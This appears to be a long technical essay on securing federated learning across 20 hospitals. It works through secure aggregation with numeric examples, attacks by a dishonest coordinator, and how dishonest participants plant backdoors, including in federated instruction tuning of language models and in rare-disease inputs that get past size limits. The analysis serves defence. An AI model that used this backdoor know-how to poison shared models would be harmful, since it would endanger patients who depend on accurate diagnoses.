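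Checking for tampering does not help if the weakness is part of the agreed design. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) studied training in which participants adjust only a small set of added parameters, which normally gives an attacker less to work from. The coordinator in their study openly specified a model with extra parameters that record the position of each part of the image. These parameters improved the model's accuracy, which gave participants a reason to accept them, but also cut the reconstruction error on small photographs to roughly a tenth. Most of the tests used a single image and a single step, which is far from hospital practice. Still, a hospital that compared the model it received with the published design would have found no discrepancy, so someone independent of the coordinator has to review the design itself.

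### Trusting the coordinator or hiding the updates

Du and colleagues call reconstruction attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", and Guo and colleagues think participants need not worry about current ones if they use complex networks, large batches and several local steps, and check every model they receive. On this view, the coordinator can see each update, so the project keeps its defences against bad participants, while a contract forbids the coordinator to analyse or keep the updates and auditors verify that it complies.

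Those defences can greatly reduce the damage done by a bad participant. Raggio and colleagues also replaced one centre's training data with noise. When that was the largest centre, the average error at the outside test centre rose from 107 to 787 Hounsfield units, the brightness scale of CT scans, and the model became useless. When the updates were combined by taking their median instead of their average, the error was 131. They recommend secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences, but they tested them separately, and under secure aggregation the coordinator sees only a sum, from which it cannot compute a median.

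Others think it unwise to rely on the coordinator's restraint. In *FLiPD*, Chandran, Önen and Schneider accept that reputable organisations have an interest in running the protocol correctly, but assume that they may still try to learn from the data. An honest coordinator can also suffer a break-in. Even if one attack on the updates fails, anyone who copied them can try again when a better method appears, and a contract cannot retrieve the copies.

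Regulators may also be cautious. In 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, explored training a joint model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, IMY, concluded that exchanging models would amount to disclosing personal data, because one provider could extract data about the other's patients, even if doing so would be "cumbersome". IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023) notes that the pilot used no real personal data, so the conclusion rested on the possibility of a leak rather than an actual one.

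According to Valadi and colleagues, the project went no further, though Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning if the parties assess the risks properly. The case does not apply directly to 20 hospitals, and IMY said that its conclusion might not apply to other forms of federated learning. With only two participants, each can work out the other's update from the average, so hiding the updates from a coordinator would not have solved the problem.

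Visible updates are defensible if a project meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | The 20 hospitals |
|---|---|
| Every update combines many images and many training steps | Met: 1,000 images, batches of 50, 100 steps |
| Independent experts review the model's design, and hospitals check each version they receive | Feasible, if the hospitals agree to do it |
| The coordinator deletes updates after each round and admits auditors | A contract can require this |
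| Reconstruction attacks on the project's own model fail | Likely, but nobody has tested this small model |
| Membership inference fails, or membership reveals nothing sensitive | Unknown |
| Data protection authorities and ethics boards accept the arrangement | The hospitals have to ask |

The fifth condition is the difficult one because the university that runs the coordinator may have a teaching hospital, and so may hold scans of patients who were also treated elsewhere. The hospitals could test this risk by running the membership attack on public images. Each simulated hospital would have 1,000 images, and the simulated coordinator would hold only the scans it could realistically obtain. If the attack did little better than guessing, visible updates and a median would be the better choice, because two dishonest hospitals could do more harm than a curious university. If the results were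 close to those that Raggio and colleagues found, the hospitals should hide the updates.

They have not run this test and have already assumed that the university may be curious, so they decide to hide the updates. They will need another way to limit what the two dishonest hospitals can do.

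## Hiding the updates with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known protocol, designed at Google for phones, which have slow connections and often drop out halfway. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The coordinator receives only masked updates, but the masks cancel when it adds the updates together.

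### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose hospitals 1, 2 and 3 have updates of 7, 12 and 5 for a single parameter. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which means that results wrap around at 100, so 124 becomes 24 and −97 becomes 3. Hospitals 1 and 2 share the mask 31, hospitals 1 and 3 share 58, and hospitals 2 and 3 share 44. In each pair, the lower-numbered hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

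| Hospital | Update | Calculation | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 + 31 + 58 = 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 − 31 + 44 = 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 − 58 − 44 = −97 | 3 |

The coordinator adds 96, 25 and 3 and gets 124, which wraps around to 24. This is also the sum of 7, 12 and 5.

The coordinator learns nothing about the third hospital's update from the number 3. That hospital's two masks together are equally likely to shift its update by any amount from 0 to 99, so every possible update is equally likely to produce a 3. Together, the three messages reveal only their total. The wrap-around is essential because without it, an unusually large message would suggest a large update.

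Real updates consist of decimals, many of them negative. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the protocol, turns them into whole numbers by cutting off extreme values, rescaling and rounding. The wrap-around point must be higher than any sum honest participants could produce. In the small example, the three hospitals could agree to keep their numbers between 0 and 33, so their sum never exceeds 99. If the 20 hospitals in the larger project use numbers from 0 to 65,535, which take 16 bits each, the sum can reach 1,310,700, which takes 21 bits. An update of 1,000,000 parameters then grows from 2 megabytes to about 2.6.

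### Agreeing on masks through the coordinator

Each pair of hospitals agrees on one short secret and feeds it into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. Both hospitals get the same list, which saves them from sending each other a million random masks in each round.

The phones in the original design could communicate only through the server, so they had to agree on a secret without the server learning it. Diffie-Hellman key agreement makes this possible. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Hospital 1 picks a private key of 3 and publishes the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. Hospital 3 picks 9 and publishes the remainder of 5⁹, which is 11. Each then raises the other's published number to the power of its own key. The remainders of 11³ and 10⁹ are both 20, so 20 is their shared secret. An eavesdropper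 sees only 10 and 11 and would have to work out the private keys from them. This is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on ordinary computers with the very large numbers used in real systems.

### Rescuing the sum when a hospital drops out

If the third hospital loses its connection before sending its masked update, the coordinator holds only 96 and 25, which add up to 121, or 21 after wrapping around. The correct sum for the remaining two hospitals is 19. The extra 2 comes from the masks 58 and 44, which no longer cancel and add up to 102, or 2 after wrapping around.

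To prepare for this, every hospital splits its private key into shares and gives one to each of the others. A threshold number of shares is enough to recover the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, the third hospital can hide its key, 9, as the starting height of a straight line that rises by a secret amount, say 6, at each step. The shares are 15, 21 and 27, the heights after one, two and three steps. Anyone with the first two shares can see that the line rises by 6 and subtract 6 from 15 to get 9. Someone with only one share cannot find the key, because a line through a single point can start at any height. The real method, Shamir's secret sharing, uses curves for higher thresholds and again works with remainders. Once the coordinator has the key, it can recompute both missing masks and correct the sum.

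This repair can expose the third hospital's update if the hospital was only slow and its message, 3, arrives after the coordinator has recovered the masks. The coordinator can then add 102 to 3 and get 105, which wraps around to 5, the hospital's true update.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore gave each participant a second mask of its own. If the third hospital's own mask is 40, it sends 43 instead of 3, and a coordinator that knows the shared masks gets only 45. Each hospital also splits the seed of its own mask into shares held by the others. The others release shares of a hospital's key if it has dropped out, or shares of its seed if its update arrived, but never both.

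The full protocol has five rounds of messages:

1. Each hospital creates its keys and publishes the public ones through the coordinator.
2. Each hospital splits its private key and the seed of its own mask into shares, and sends every other hospital one encrypted share of each.
3. Each hospital adds all its masks to its update and sends the result.
4. The coordinator announces whose updates arrived. The hospitals sign this list and check one another's signatures, so that the coordinator cannot tell some of them that a hospital dropped out and others that it did not.
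5. The hospitals release the appropriate shares, and the coordinator removes the remaining masks.

Round 4 is needed only against a dishonest coordinator. The threshold should also be more than half of the participants. With 20 hospitals and a threshold of 11, a coordinator that wanted both secrets of one hospital would need 11 hospitals to release shares of the key and 11 others to release shares of the seed, but there are only 20. If two hospitals colluded with the coordinator, they could each release both kinds of share, making 22 releases possible, so the threshold would have to be 12. The project would then survive eight dropouts per round instead of nine.

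### Cheaper versions for large groups

Dropouts account for most of the server's computing time. In the 2017 prototype, with 500 participants and 100,000 numbers per update, the server needed 2 seconds of computing when nobody dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. The time rose because, for every missing participant, the server had to recompute a separate mask for each participant who remained.

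Later versions reduced the number of masks. In *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues had each participant share masks with only a few randomly chosen neighbours. Against an honest-but-curious server, each participant's workload in a group of a billion was then the same as in a group of a thousand under the earlier protocol. With stronger protection, each participant in a group of 10,000 had to communicate with only 3% of the others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the change cut the server's communication and checking from the order of N² to N log N, where N is the number of participants.

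In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) replaced the method of generating masks with one from lattice cryptography. This made the participants' computation two to eight times faster, though they had to send slightly more data. They also added proofs that hidden updates stay within a size limit.

Waiting is another problem with phones. If ten suitable phones check in every second, collecting 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and the first may have left by the time the last arrive. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) lets each phone send a single message whenever it is ready. A small committee then helps decrypt the total. The server must not collude with a majority of the committee.

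These savings matter little to 20 hospitals, which form only 190 pairs and can all be online at an agreed time. Each hospital would generate 20 million mask numbers per round, which would take about a third of a second at the speed of the 2017 prototype.

### What the coordinator can no longer check

Suppose the third hospital is dishonest and submits 80 instead of 5. Leaving out the hospitals' own masks again, it sends 80 − 58 − 44 = −22, which wraps around to 78. The coordinator adds 96, 25 and 78 and gets 199, which wraps around to 99. It has no reason to suspect a 78 more than a 3, since both look random. The hospitals agreed to keep their updates between 0 and 33, but the masks don't enforce this rule. The total also looks possible, because three honest hospitals with updates of 33 would produce 99 too.

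The coordinator has lost three checks:

- **Size.** It cannot see that one update is far larger than it should be.
- **Comparison.** It cannot take a median, look for outliers, or compare a hospital's update with that hospital's earlier ones.
- **Tracing.** If the model gets worse after a round, it cannot tell which hospital caused the damage.

*SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can therefore submit any erroneous parameters. The participants could in principle run the usual outlier tests jointly on encrypted updates, but Lycklama and colleagues consider general methods for this too resource-intensive to be practical.

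The coordinator can still test the new model and reject a round that clearly made it worse. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest running the protocol again with different participants if the result is obviously malformed. A phone company can do this easily, but a project with 20 hospitals has no other participants to use. They also concede that a participant could double its real values without anyone noticing.

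The coordinator might try to find the culprit by repeating the round with one hospital left out at a time. If the other hospitals send the same updates again, the coordinator can subtract the sum of their 19 updates from the sum of all 20 to get the missing hospital's update exactly. The search therefore exposes the updates of honest hospitals as well as dishonest ones.

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that the protocol keeps honest participants' inputs private, even against participants or a server that break its rules, but wrote that also guaranteeing a correct result is "much harder". A dishonest participant can submit numbers outside the agreed range, hand out inconsistent shares, or release wrong ones. If someone reports the share 21 in the example as 22, the coordinator recovers a key of 8 instead of 9 and computes masks unrelated to the real ones. An attacker can also send malformed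 messages that cause enough other participants to stop for the round to fail. Bonawitz and colleagues left identifying such participants to future work, because assigning blame is subtle and often takes extra rounds.

### What the sum still reveals

The sum can still reveal information. If the three hospitals each send a value from 0 to 33 and the sum is 99, the coordinator knows that each sent exactly 33. If the sum is 24, it knows that none sent more than 24. Larger groups usually hide individuals better. *ACORN* states that practical applications need at least 100 to 10,000 participants in each sum, depending on the task, to achieve acceptable privacy and accuracy. A group of 20 hospitals is well below that. However, each hospital's update already combines 1,000 images, whereas a phone holds one person's data.

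The coordinator can learn more by comparing rounds with different participants. Suppose the three hospitals would send the same updates every time, and each of them misses one of three rounds:

- Hospitals 1 and 2 take part, and the sum is 19.
- Hospitals 1 and 3 take part, and the sum is 12.
- Hospitals 2 and 3 take part, and the sum is 17.

Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 14, which is twice the first hospital's update. The coordinator now knows that this update is 7 and can calculate the other two. Chandran and colleagues list this kind of comparison among the threats that secure aggregation does not remove.

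Real updates change from round to round, which makes the calculation harder. Lam and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind in 2021, but it worked only if the coordinator kept sending the same model, the coordinator knew who had taken part, and the participants trained on the same data every time. Hospitals would usually meet the last two conditions, since their names are known and their images stay the same. They can prevent the first by refusing to train twice on the same model. It also helps if all 20 take part in every round, because each sum then covers the same group.

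Another option is to hide the sum from the coordinator too. In *Secure Aggregation with an Oblivious Server*, Sun (2023) describes a protocol in which the server only passes messages along and learns nothing, while the participants obtain the sum. This would suit hospitals that worry more about the university than about one another. However, the university could no longer test the model between rounds, so one of the hospitals would have to. To make the sum itself safe to reveal, the participants have to add noise, which reduces accuracy.

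### A coordinator that sends different models

The security proof assumes that the coordinator cannot influence the numbers that participants put into the sum. In federated learning it can, because every update depends on the model that the coordinator sent out. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a dishonest coordinator can use this influence to isolate one participant's update, regardless of how many others take part or how secure the protocol is.

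Their first attack uses the ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the coordinator sets a unit's weights to 0 and its bias to −1, the unit computes −1 for every image and always outputs zero. Small changes to its parameters then don't affect the error, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change them. The coordinator sends a model full of these units to 19 hospitals and the real model to the twentieth. The 19 hospitals return updates of zero, except for a few parameters in the last layer that the attacker can ignore, so the rest of the sum is the twentieth hospital's update.

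The 19 hospitals would easily notice that training had changed almost nothing. A second attack is much harder to detect because it needs only two parameters. The coordinator sets them up to change for the target only if its batch contains a particular image, and never to change for anyone else. It then checks their values in the sum. On three collections of small photographs, Pasquini and colleagues could tell whether the image was present with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128. The attack never missed the image, but it sometimes raised a false alarm when the batch contained a similar one. False alarms were more common with larger batches, so the attack would be less reliable against hospitals that train on 1,000 images per round.

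Pasquini and colleagues proposed several countermeasures:

- Participants refuse to send an update if training has changed nothing. This stops the first attack but not the second.
- Participants compare what they received. Each one computes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes, then signs it and sends it to the others. If two hashes differ, everyone stops. This can take an extra round of messages.
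- Participants derive their masks from both the shared secret and the model. Two hospitals with different models then get different masks, which do not cancel, and the coordinator sees a meaningless sum. This takes no extra round.

The second and third measures require participants to know one another's public keys in advance. Otherwise a dishonest coordinator could invent 19 hospitals, join as all of them and subtract their updates from the sum to reveal the one real hospital's update. Phones need a trusted registry of keys, but 20 hospitals can exchange keys when they sign the contract.

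None of these measures helps if the coordinator sends every hospital the same harmful model. That model can include a layer that copies training records into the updates, as in the attack on clinical texts described earlier, though secure aggregation may still hide which hospital a record came from. The hospitals therefore have to check the model's design as well as compare its hashes. Noise can also limit the damage, but only if the hospitals add it themselves, since a dishonest coordinator could leave it out.

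The 20 hospitals assumed that the university would follow the protocol, and under that assumption they don't need protection against being sent different models. But making the masks depend on the model adds almost no overhead, and it protects the hospitals if someone breaks into the university's server and sends them different models.

### Masks that repeat

Setting up new masks takes time, so some designers have tried to reuse them, which is dangerous. If the third hospital's masks always add up to −102, it sends 3 when its update is 5 and 7 when its update is 9. The messages differ by 4, the same amount as the updates.

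Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, found this weakness in MicroSecAgg, a protocol that sets up its masks once and uses them in every round. They warn that an attacker could use the differences to infer training data. The attack may be harder than they suggest, because participants in MicroSecAgg send a base raised to the power of the masked number, and the base changes every round. The attacker would first have to recover the exponent. In any case, participants can easily fix the weakness by keeping the same secret for the whole project but combining it with the round number before generating the masks, as other protocols already do.

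### From masks to trusted hardware

Google used secure aggregation on a large scale. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report that it helped to train language models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, and models that select text on Android. An efficient version handled millions of parameters and thousands of phones per round. They also wanted to move towards trusted hardware, like the sealed processor area in the FeTS brain tumour project.

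By September 2026, Google had a new system of this kind in production for Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes masking and its successor Willow as parts of the old system. In the new one, phones encrypt and upload their training data, and sealed processors on Google's servers train the model, which the phones used to do. Each phone can check beforehand which programs will be able to decrypt its data, and outsiders can read those programs in a public log.

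Google made the change because phones could train only fairly small models, and coordinating thousands of them was difficult when they came and went unpredictably. Phone owners also could not verify what the old server did with the sums. Once all the data have arrived, the new system can decide when to use each phone's contribution, which allows better accuracy with less privacy loss. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

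Meta also relies on trusted hardware. Its Papaya system for federated learning combines updates inside sealed areas of Intel processors. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for collecting statistics from phones. Apple has used aggregators that do not collude, according to the 2024 Google paper.

Most of Google's reasons do not apply to the 20 hospitals, which have proper computers and predictable schedules. Google's new design would also require them to upload encrypted images, but the project's rules forbid images from leaving the hospitals. Sealed hardware that receives only updates, as in Papaya or FeTS, would comply with the rules and could even compare individual updates, but the hospitals would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They choose masks instead, with a threshold of 12 in case the two dishonest hospitals collude with the university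 after all.

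## Estimating the harm a dishonest participant can do

The 20 hospitals have decided to hide their updates, so they need to know how much damage the two dishonest ones could do unseen. In published experiments, the damage ranges from no measurable effect to complete control of the model. Most of the difference comes from the attacker's goal, whether it can send an update of any size, how many rounds it joins, and whether honest participants have images like the ones it targets.

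### Lowering the model's overall accuracy

The crudest attack is to send random numbers. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) tried this with one attacker among 11 honest participants. Plain averaging failed completely, while a trimmed mean still reached nearly 80% accuracy.

Tampering with the training data can do similar damage if enough participants do it. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (2025) tested this on electrocardiograms, in a setup where each participant trains only part of the network and a server trains the rest. With the largest share of dishonest participants tested, indiscriminate poisoning cut accuracy from 88.87% to 33.87%. Attacks meant to cause particular errors lowered accuracy much less because they corrupted fewer records.

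Raggio and colleagues varied the amount of corruption and the centre it came from. They blended random noise into one centre's scans, so "10% noise" means nine parts scan to one part noise. The table gives the resulting error at the outside test centre under plain averaging. The error without poisoning was 107 Hounsfield units (HU), and all errors in the table are in HU.

| Poisoned centre | 10% noise | 50% noise | 100% noise |
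|---|---|---|---|
| B (14 patients) | 104 | 117 | 223 |
| A (15 patients) | 111 | 122 | 192 |
| C (21 patients) | 119 | 180 | 624 |
| D (29 patients) | 121 | 207 | 787 |

The larger centres did far more harm, as expected when averaging gives them more weight. Centre D had 37% of the patients at the four training centres. Each hospital in the invented project has only 5% of the images, so corrupted scans at one of them should do much less damage than at centre D. If a hospital rewrites its update instead, its share of the images does not limit the damage it can do.

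Anyone who tests the model will notice an error of 787. The 10% column is harder to interpret, because noise at centre B gave a slightly lower error than no poisoning, and the largest rise, about 13 units, is close to the spread the team reports for the unpoisoned model. Raggio and colleagues conclude that poisoning this mild may look like an ordinary difference between scanners. They worry that small, systematic errors in brightness could carry over into radiotherapy doses, because routine checks mostly test whether the anatomy looks plausible. Their figures show that mild poisoning is hard to detect, but are weak evidence that it does much harm.

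Under secure aggregation, the university can still notice a large loss of accuracy by testing each new model, but it cannot trace the cause. An attacker that sends noise in every round could therefore stop the project from ever producing a model.

### Planting a backdoor while accuracy stays high

A backdoor can go undetected in this kind of test because it affects so few images. Suppose the university tests each version on 5,000 images, and 15 of them show a rare tumour. If a backdoor makes the model miss all 15, accuracy falls from, say, 95% to 94.7%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

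*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared both kinds of attack on models trained in one place. Swapping labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of the images with the trigger, while accuracy on handwritten digits changed by less than 1.2 percentage points. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), poisoning 1% of a collection of pneumonia X-rays created a backdoor that worked 98.9% of the time. In the hospitals' project, 1% would be 200 images, a fifth of one hospital's data.

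Those two studies pooled their data, so the poisoned images influenced the model directly. In federated learning, the coordinator averages a dishonest participant's update with many honest ones, which weakens the backdoor. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration that an attacker can overcome this by enlarging its update. Averaging over 20 hospitals reduces each update to a twentieth of its size, so an attacker that enlarges its update twentyfold cancels the reduction. The attacker is using the −119 trick from the first section, but applying it to a whole model that it has trained to be accurate on everything except its chosen inputs.

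In their main experiment, 100 simulated participants trained a classifier of small colour photographs, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. One malicious participant in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on other images. The success rate then fell gradually. Tampering only with training data had no effect in one round. With repeated attempts, an attacker that controlled 1% of participants and enlarged their updates did as well as one that controlled 20% and only tampered with their data.

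The second experiment trained a model to predict the next word in posts from about 80,000 Reddit users. Eight attackers were enough to make the model suggest a chosen word half the time. The same result would take at least 50 times as many data-tampering attackers, but the paper is inconsistent about the number. Its introduction gives 400, while its results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.

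Bagdasaryan and colleagues also pointed out that secure aggregation makes the attack easier, because it hides the attacker's update. Showing the coordinator every update would not have solved the problem, because the researchers trained backdoored models to resemble honest ones, and these passed several tests for abnormal updates.

Attackers who follow the training instructions and only tamper with their data are much weaker. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites evidence that averaging can make label swapping largely ineffective. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studied language models trained with attackers who had poisoned a tenth of their examples. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when 10% of participants were attackers, but more than 60% of the time when 40% were. In *Federated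 Art Chase* (2026), three participants with 34% of the total weight planted an image backdoor that worked only 22% of the time after 50 rounds, while accuracy stayed at 97%.

Two dishonest hospitals out of 20 are 10% of the participants. These results suggest that the project could probably tolerate them if they could only tamper with ordinary images. The participating hospitals therefore have good reason to prevent anyone from enlarging an update.

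### What a size limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much protection a norm bound gives, assuming the coordinator can enforce it. An update's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers and measures the update's overall size. The bound is the largest norm that the coordinator accepts. Enforcing it on hidden updates takes special proofs, which these experiments did not cover.

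The experiments tested two backdoors in each of two image tasks, one on common inputs and one on rare inputs, with one dishonest participant in the round. In one task, the rare inputs were sevens from a collection of digits that Swedish priests wrote in church records. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) had used the same collection for the same purpose.

| | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
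|---|---|---|
| Participants in all | 3,383 | 100 |
| Participants per round | 30 | 40 |
| Backdoor on common inputs | sevens read as ones | green cars labelled as birds |
| Backdoor on rare inputs | European-style sevens read as ones | Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks |
| One enlarged update, no bound | backdoor planted at once | backdoor planted at once |
| One update, with a bound | fails | fails |
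| Attack in every round, with a bound, common inputs | success stays below 10% | success stays below 10% |
| Attack in every round, with a bound, rare inputs | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |

The attacker sent the single update in the fifth round, when the model was already accurate and honest updates had become small. The attacker enlarged it by a factor of 30 for the digits and 100 for the photographs. With the bound in place, the attack failed even when the attacker used three methods that take it into account.

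Without a bound, an attacker who took part in every round kept the common-input backdoor working more than 95% of the time on digits and more than 80% on photographs. A suitable bound prevented this with almost no loss of accuracy. The honest participants far outnumbered the attacker, and their updates kept correcting the error.

A bound gives less protection when several participants attack together. On the digits, backdoors on common inputs almost never worked with up to 2 attackers among 30 participants, but worked more than half of the time with 8. On the photographs, their success rate was low with up to 2 attackers among 40, and passed 50% with 20. The project's 2 in 20 falls between these low and high shares, so the experiments don't show how well a bound would protect the hospitals' common diagnoses.

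### Planting errors on rare inputs

The rare-input backdoors got past the bound because they didn't need large updates. No honest participant had European-style sevens or Southwest planes to train on, so no honest update corrected the error, and a small malicious update in every round was enough to implant the backdoor.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of honest hospitals with similar images. Let d measure how far the planted error has shifted the model on one kind of image, where 0 means no shift and anything above 1 means a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the size limit lets each of the two dishonest hospitals raise d by 1 in its own copy of the model. Every honest hospital that has such images halves d in its copy, and the others leave it unchanged. If h honest hospitals have such images, averaging over all 20 gives

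change in d per round = 2/20 − h × (d/2)/20

The two effects balance when d = 4/h. With all 18 honest hospitals correcting the error, d settles at 0.22 and the diagnosis stays right. With four, it settles at exactly 1. With two, it climbs towards 2 and passes 1 in the fourteenth round. With none, it rises by 0.1 per round without limit, and the diagnosis is wrong after ten rounds. The figures are invented, and the model is crude because in a real network the same parameters are used for many kinds of image.

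Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. The attack weakened in all five tasks when they gave some of the rare images, correctly labelled, to honest participants, but it was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of those images. They could plant such backdoors when only 0.5% to 1% of all participants were dishonest, often by tampering only with data.

Errors on rare inputs also last longer. Lycklama and colleagues found that after a single update without a bound, the common-input backdoors almost vanished within a few rounds, while the one for European-style sevens remained after 200. The benchmark *BackFed* (2025) found that rare-input backdoors generally persist longer than those with a fixed artificial pattern, though this varied with the data.

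An attacker can also make ordinary inputs rare by altering them. When Lycklama and colleagues added a small artificial pattern to ordinary images, backdoors that had failed under the bound began to work, because no honest participant had images with that pattern. The improvement was much larger for the digits than for the photographs. A bright square in the corner of a chest X-ray would have the same effect, but someone would have to add it while the model is in use. A scan of a patient with a rare disease triggers the error without any tampering.

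Searching the finished model for such errors may not help either. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network gives a wrong answer anywhere is NP-hard, even for someone who knows every right answer, which means no known method can do it quickly for every network. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so a search may still succeed on a particular model.

### Why models memorise planted errors

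Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why an accurate model often has to learn from an image that resembles nothing else in the training data. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that a large share of their examples belong to kinds that appear only once or twice. A model that learns nothing from these examples will be wrong about every later case like them, and such cases can make up a substantial share of its errors.

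In Feldman's sense, a model has memorised an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the example, but would probably have got it wrong otherwise. Suppose the hospitals have only one scan of a certain tumour among their 20,000 images. Models trained on all the images recognise it 95% of the time, and models trained without that scan recognise it 10% of the time. The scan accounts for the difference of 85 percentage points, and it benefits the next patient with the same tumour.

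*SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) notes that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. A dishonest hospital can exploit this by supplying rare images with wrong labels, which the model learns just as it learns real rare cases. Lycklama and colleagues tested an extreme case, using images of pure random noise as the target. Even with a bound, the model learned the attacker's label for these images almost perfectly in under 100 rounds.

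According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments have confirmed Feldman's theory for image classification and for language, although it is unclear how far the formal results apply to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model to handle new combinations of rare features. If so, preventing memorisation would make the hospitals' model less accurate on these combinations as well as on the rare cases themselves. Lycklama and colleagues expect that noise and other ways of limiting memorisation would make these backdoors harder to plant, but warn that such methods involve trade-offs with accuracy and fairness.

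### Rare diseases in a small federation

In a hospital project, the rare inputs come from patients who have uncommon diseases or belong to groups that few hospitals treat. Wang and colleagues warn that such backdoors would seldom cause errors, but that those errors would disproportionately affect small groups of users. These may be the patients for whom a model is most useful, because few doctors have seen a similar case.

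The number of honest hospitals that can correct a planted error falls quickly as a disease gets rarer. If 1 in 1,000 images shows the disease and cases are spread evenly, about 11 of the 18 honest hospitals will have at least one. At 1 in 5,000, about 3 will, fewer than the four that were borderline in the rough calculation above. At 1 in 20,000, there is about a 40% chance that none will have any. Real cases are not spread evenly, because doctors refer patients with rare diseases to specialist centres. A dishonest specialist centre may hold nearly all the images of the disease.

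Lycklama and colleagues are not very worried about rare-input attacks, because a phone is rarely selected often enough to carry one out. In the digit task, random selection would pick a given participant about once in 113 rounds, so 75 turns would take almost 8,500 rounds. Between turns, honest participants would also have time to weaken the error. They estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all participants to maintain a lasting presence, which in a large project means hundreds of thousands of phones.

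This argument does not apply to hospitals, because a dishonest hospital takes part in every round. Hospitals also can't rely on a short project ending before the attack succeeds. Raggio and colleagues trained for only 20 rounds, fewer than the 75 the digit attack needed, but the number needed varies widely between tasks (the photograph attack needed 500) and may be lower when each participant does more training per round.

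Filtering out unusual updates could make matters worse. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (2026), a study of digital health systems, notes that differences between sites make malicious behaviour harder to detect. A filter that mistakenly excluded an honest specialist centre could remove the only correct examples of the disease.

### Backdoors in medical models

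In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in medical image classifiers trained by five simulated participants. The classifiers used CLIP, a model that links images with text. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 99.93% of colon tissue images and 100% of kidney cell images.

These figures overstate the danger, because the attack also ruined the models' accuracy. It fell from 84.74% to 18.69% on the colon images and from 58.96% to 32.07% on the kidney cells. The kidney figure was identical at all three attack strengths and for a second training method, which suggests that the model had begun to give every image the same label. If that was the label the attacker wanted, the backdoor would count as fully successful, but any test of accuracy would expose it.

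A less dramatic result in the same study is more worrying, because a coordinator that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to reject the attacked model. The model was trained with FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that keeps each participant's model close to the shared one. On the colon images, its accuracy under attack was about 76%, slightly higher than the 75.45% it reached without an attack, and the backdoor worked 51% to 56% of the time.

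The medical experiments have not tested the case that matters most to the 20 hospitals, which is a backdoor aimed at a naturally rare disease with a size limit in place. Fime and colleagues used an artificial trigger, and Raggio and colleagues used random noise. The evidence on rare-case backdoors under a size limit comes from images of digits and aeroplanes, so its rates and round counts may not carry over to medicine. However, these backdoors work because of memorisation, which applies to any model that has to learn rare cases.

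### The record of real attacks

None of these studies documents an attack on a working health federation. All the medical experiments are simulations, though some use real patients' data. The closest real case is the incorrect tumour outlines at FeTS Site 48, which were an honest mistake.

The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. A successful backdoor leaves the usual accuracy figures unchanged, and a wrong reading of one rare tumour looks like an ordinary mistake. FeTS found the errors at Site 48 only after training, although nobody there was trying to hide them. But an attacker needs a motive to corrupt a diagnostic model, and the contracts and professional staff that Shejwalkar and colleagues mention make an attack less likely. The hospitals cannot estimate the probability of an attack from this record, so they plan for what two dishonest members could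 do.

No published filter is likely to stop every attack. In its review of earlier work, *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers who adapt their updates to a defence still defeat many of these filters.

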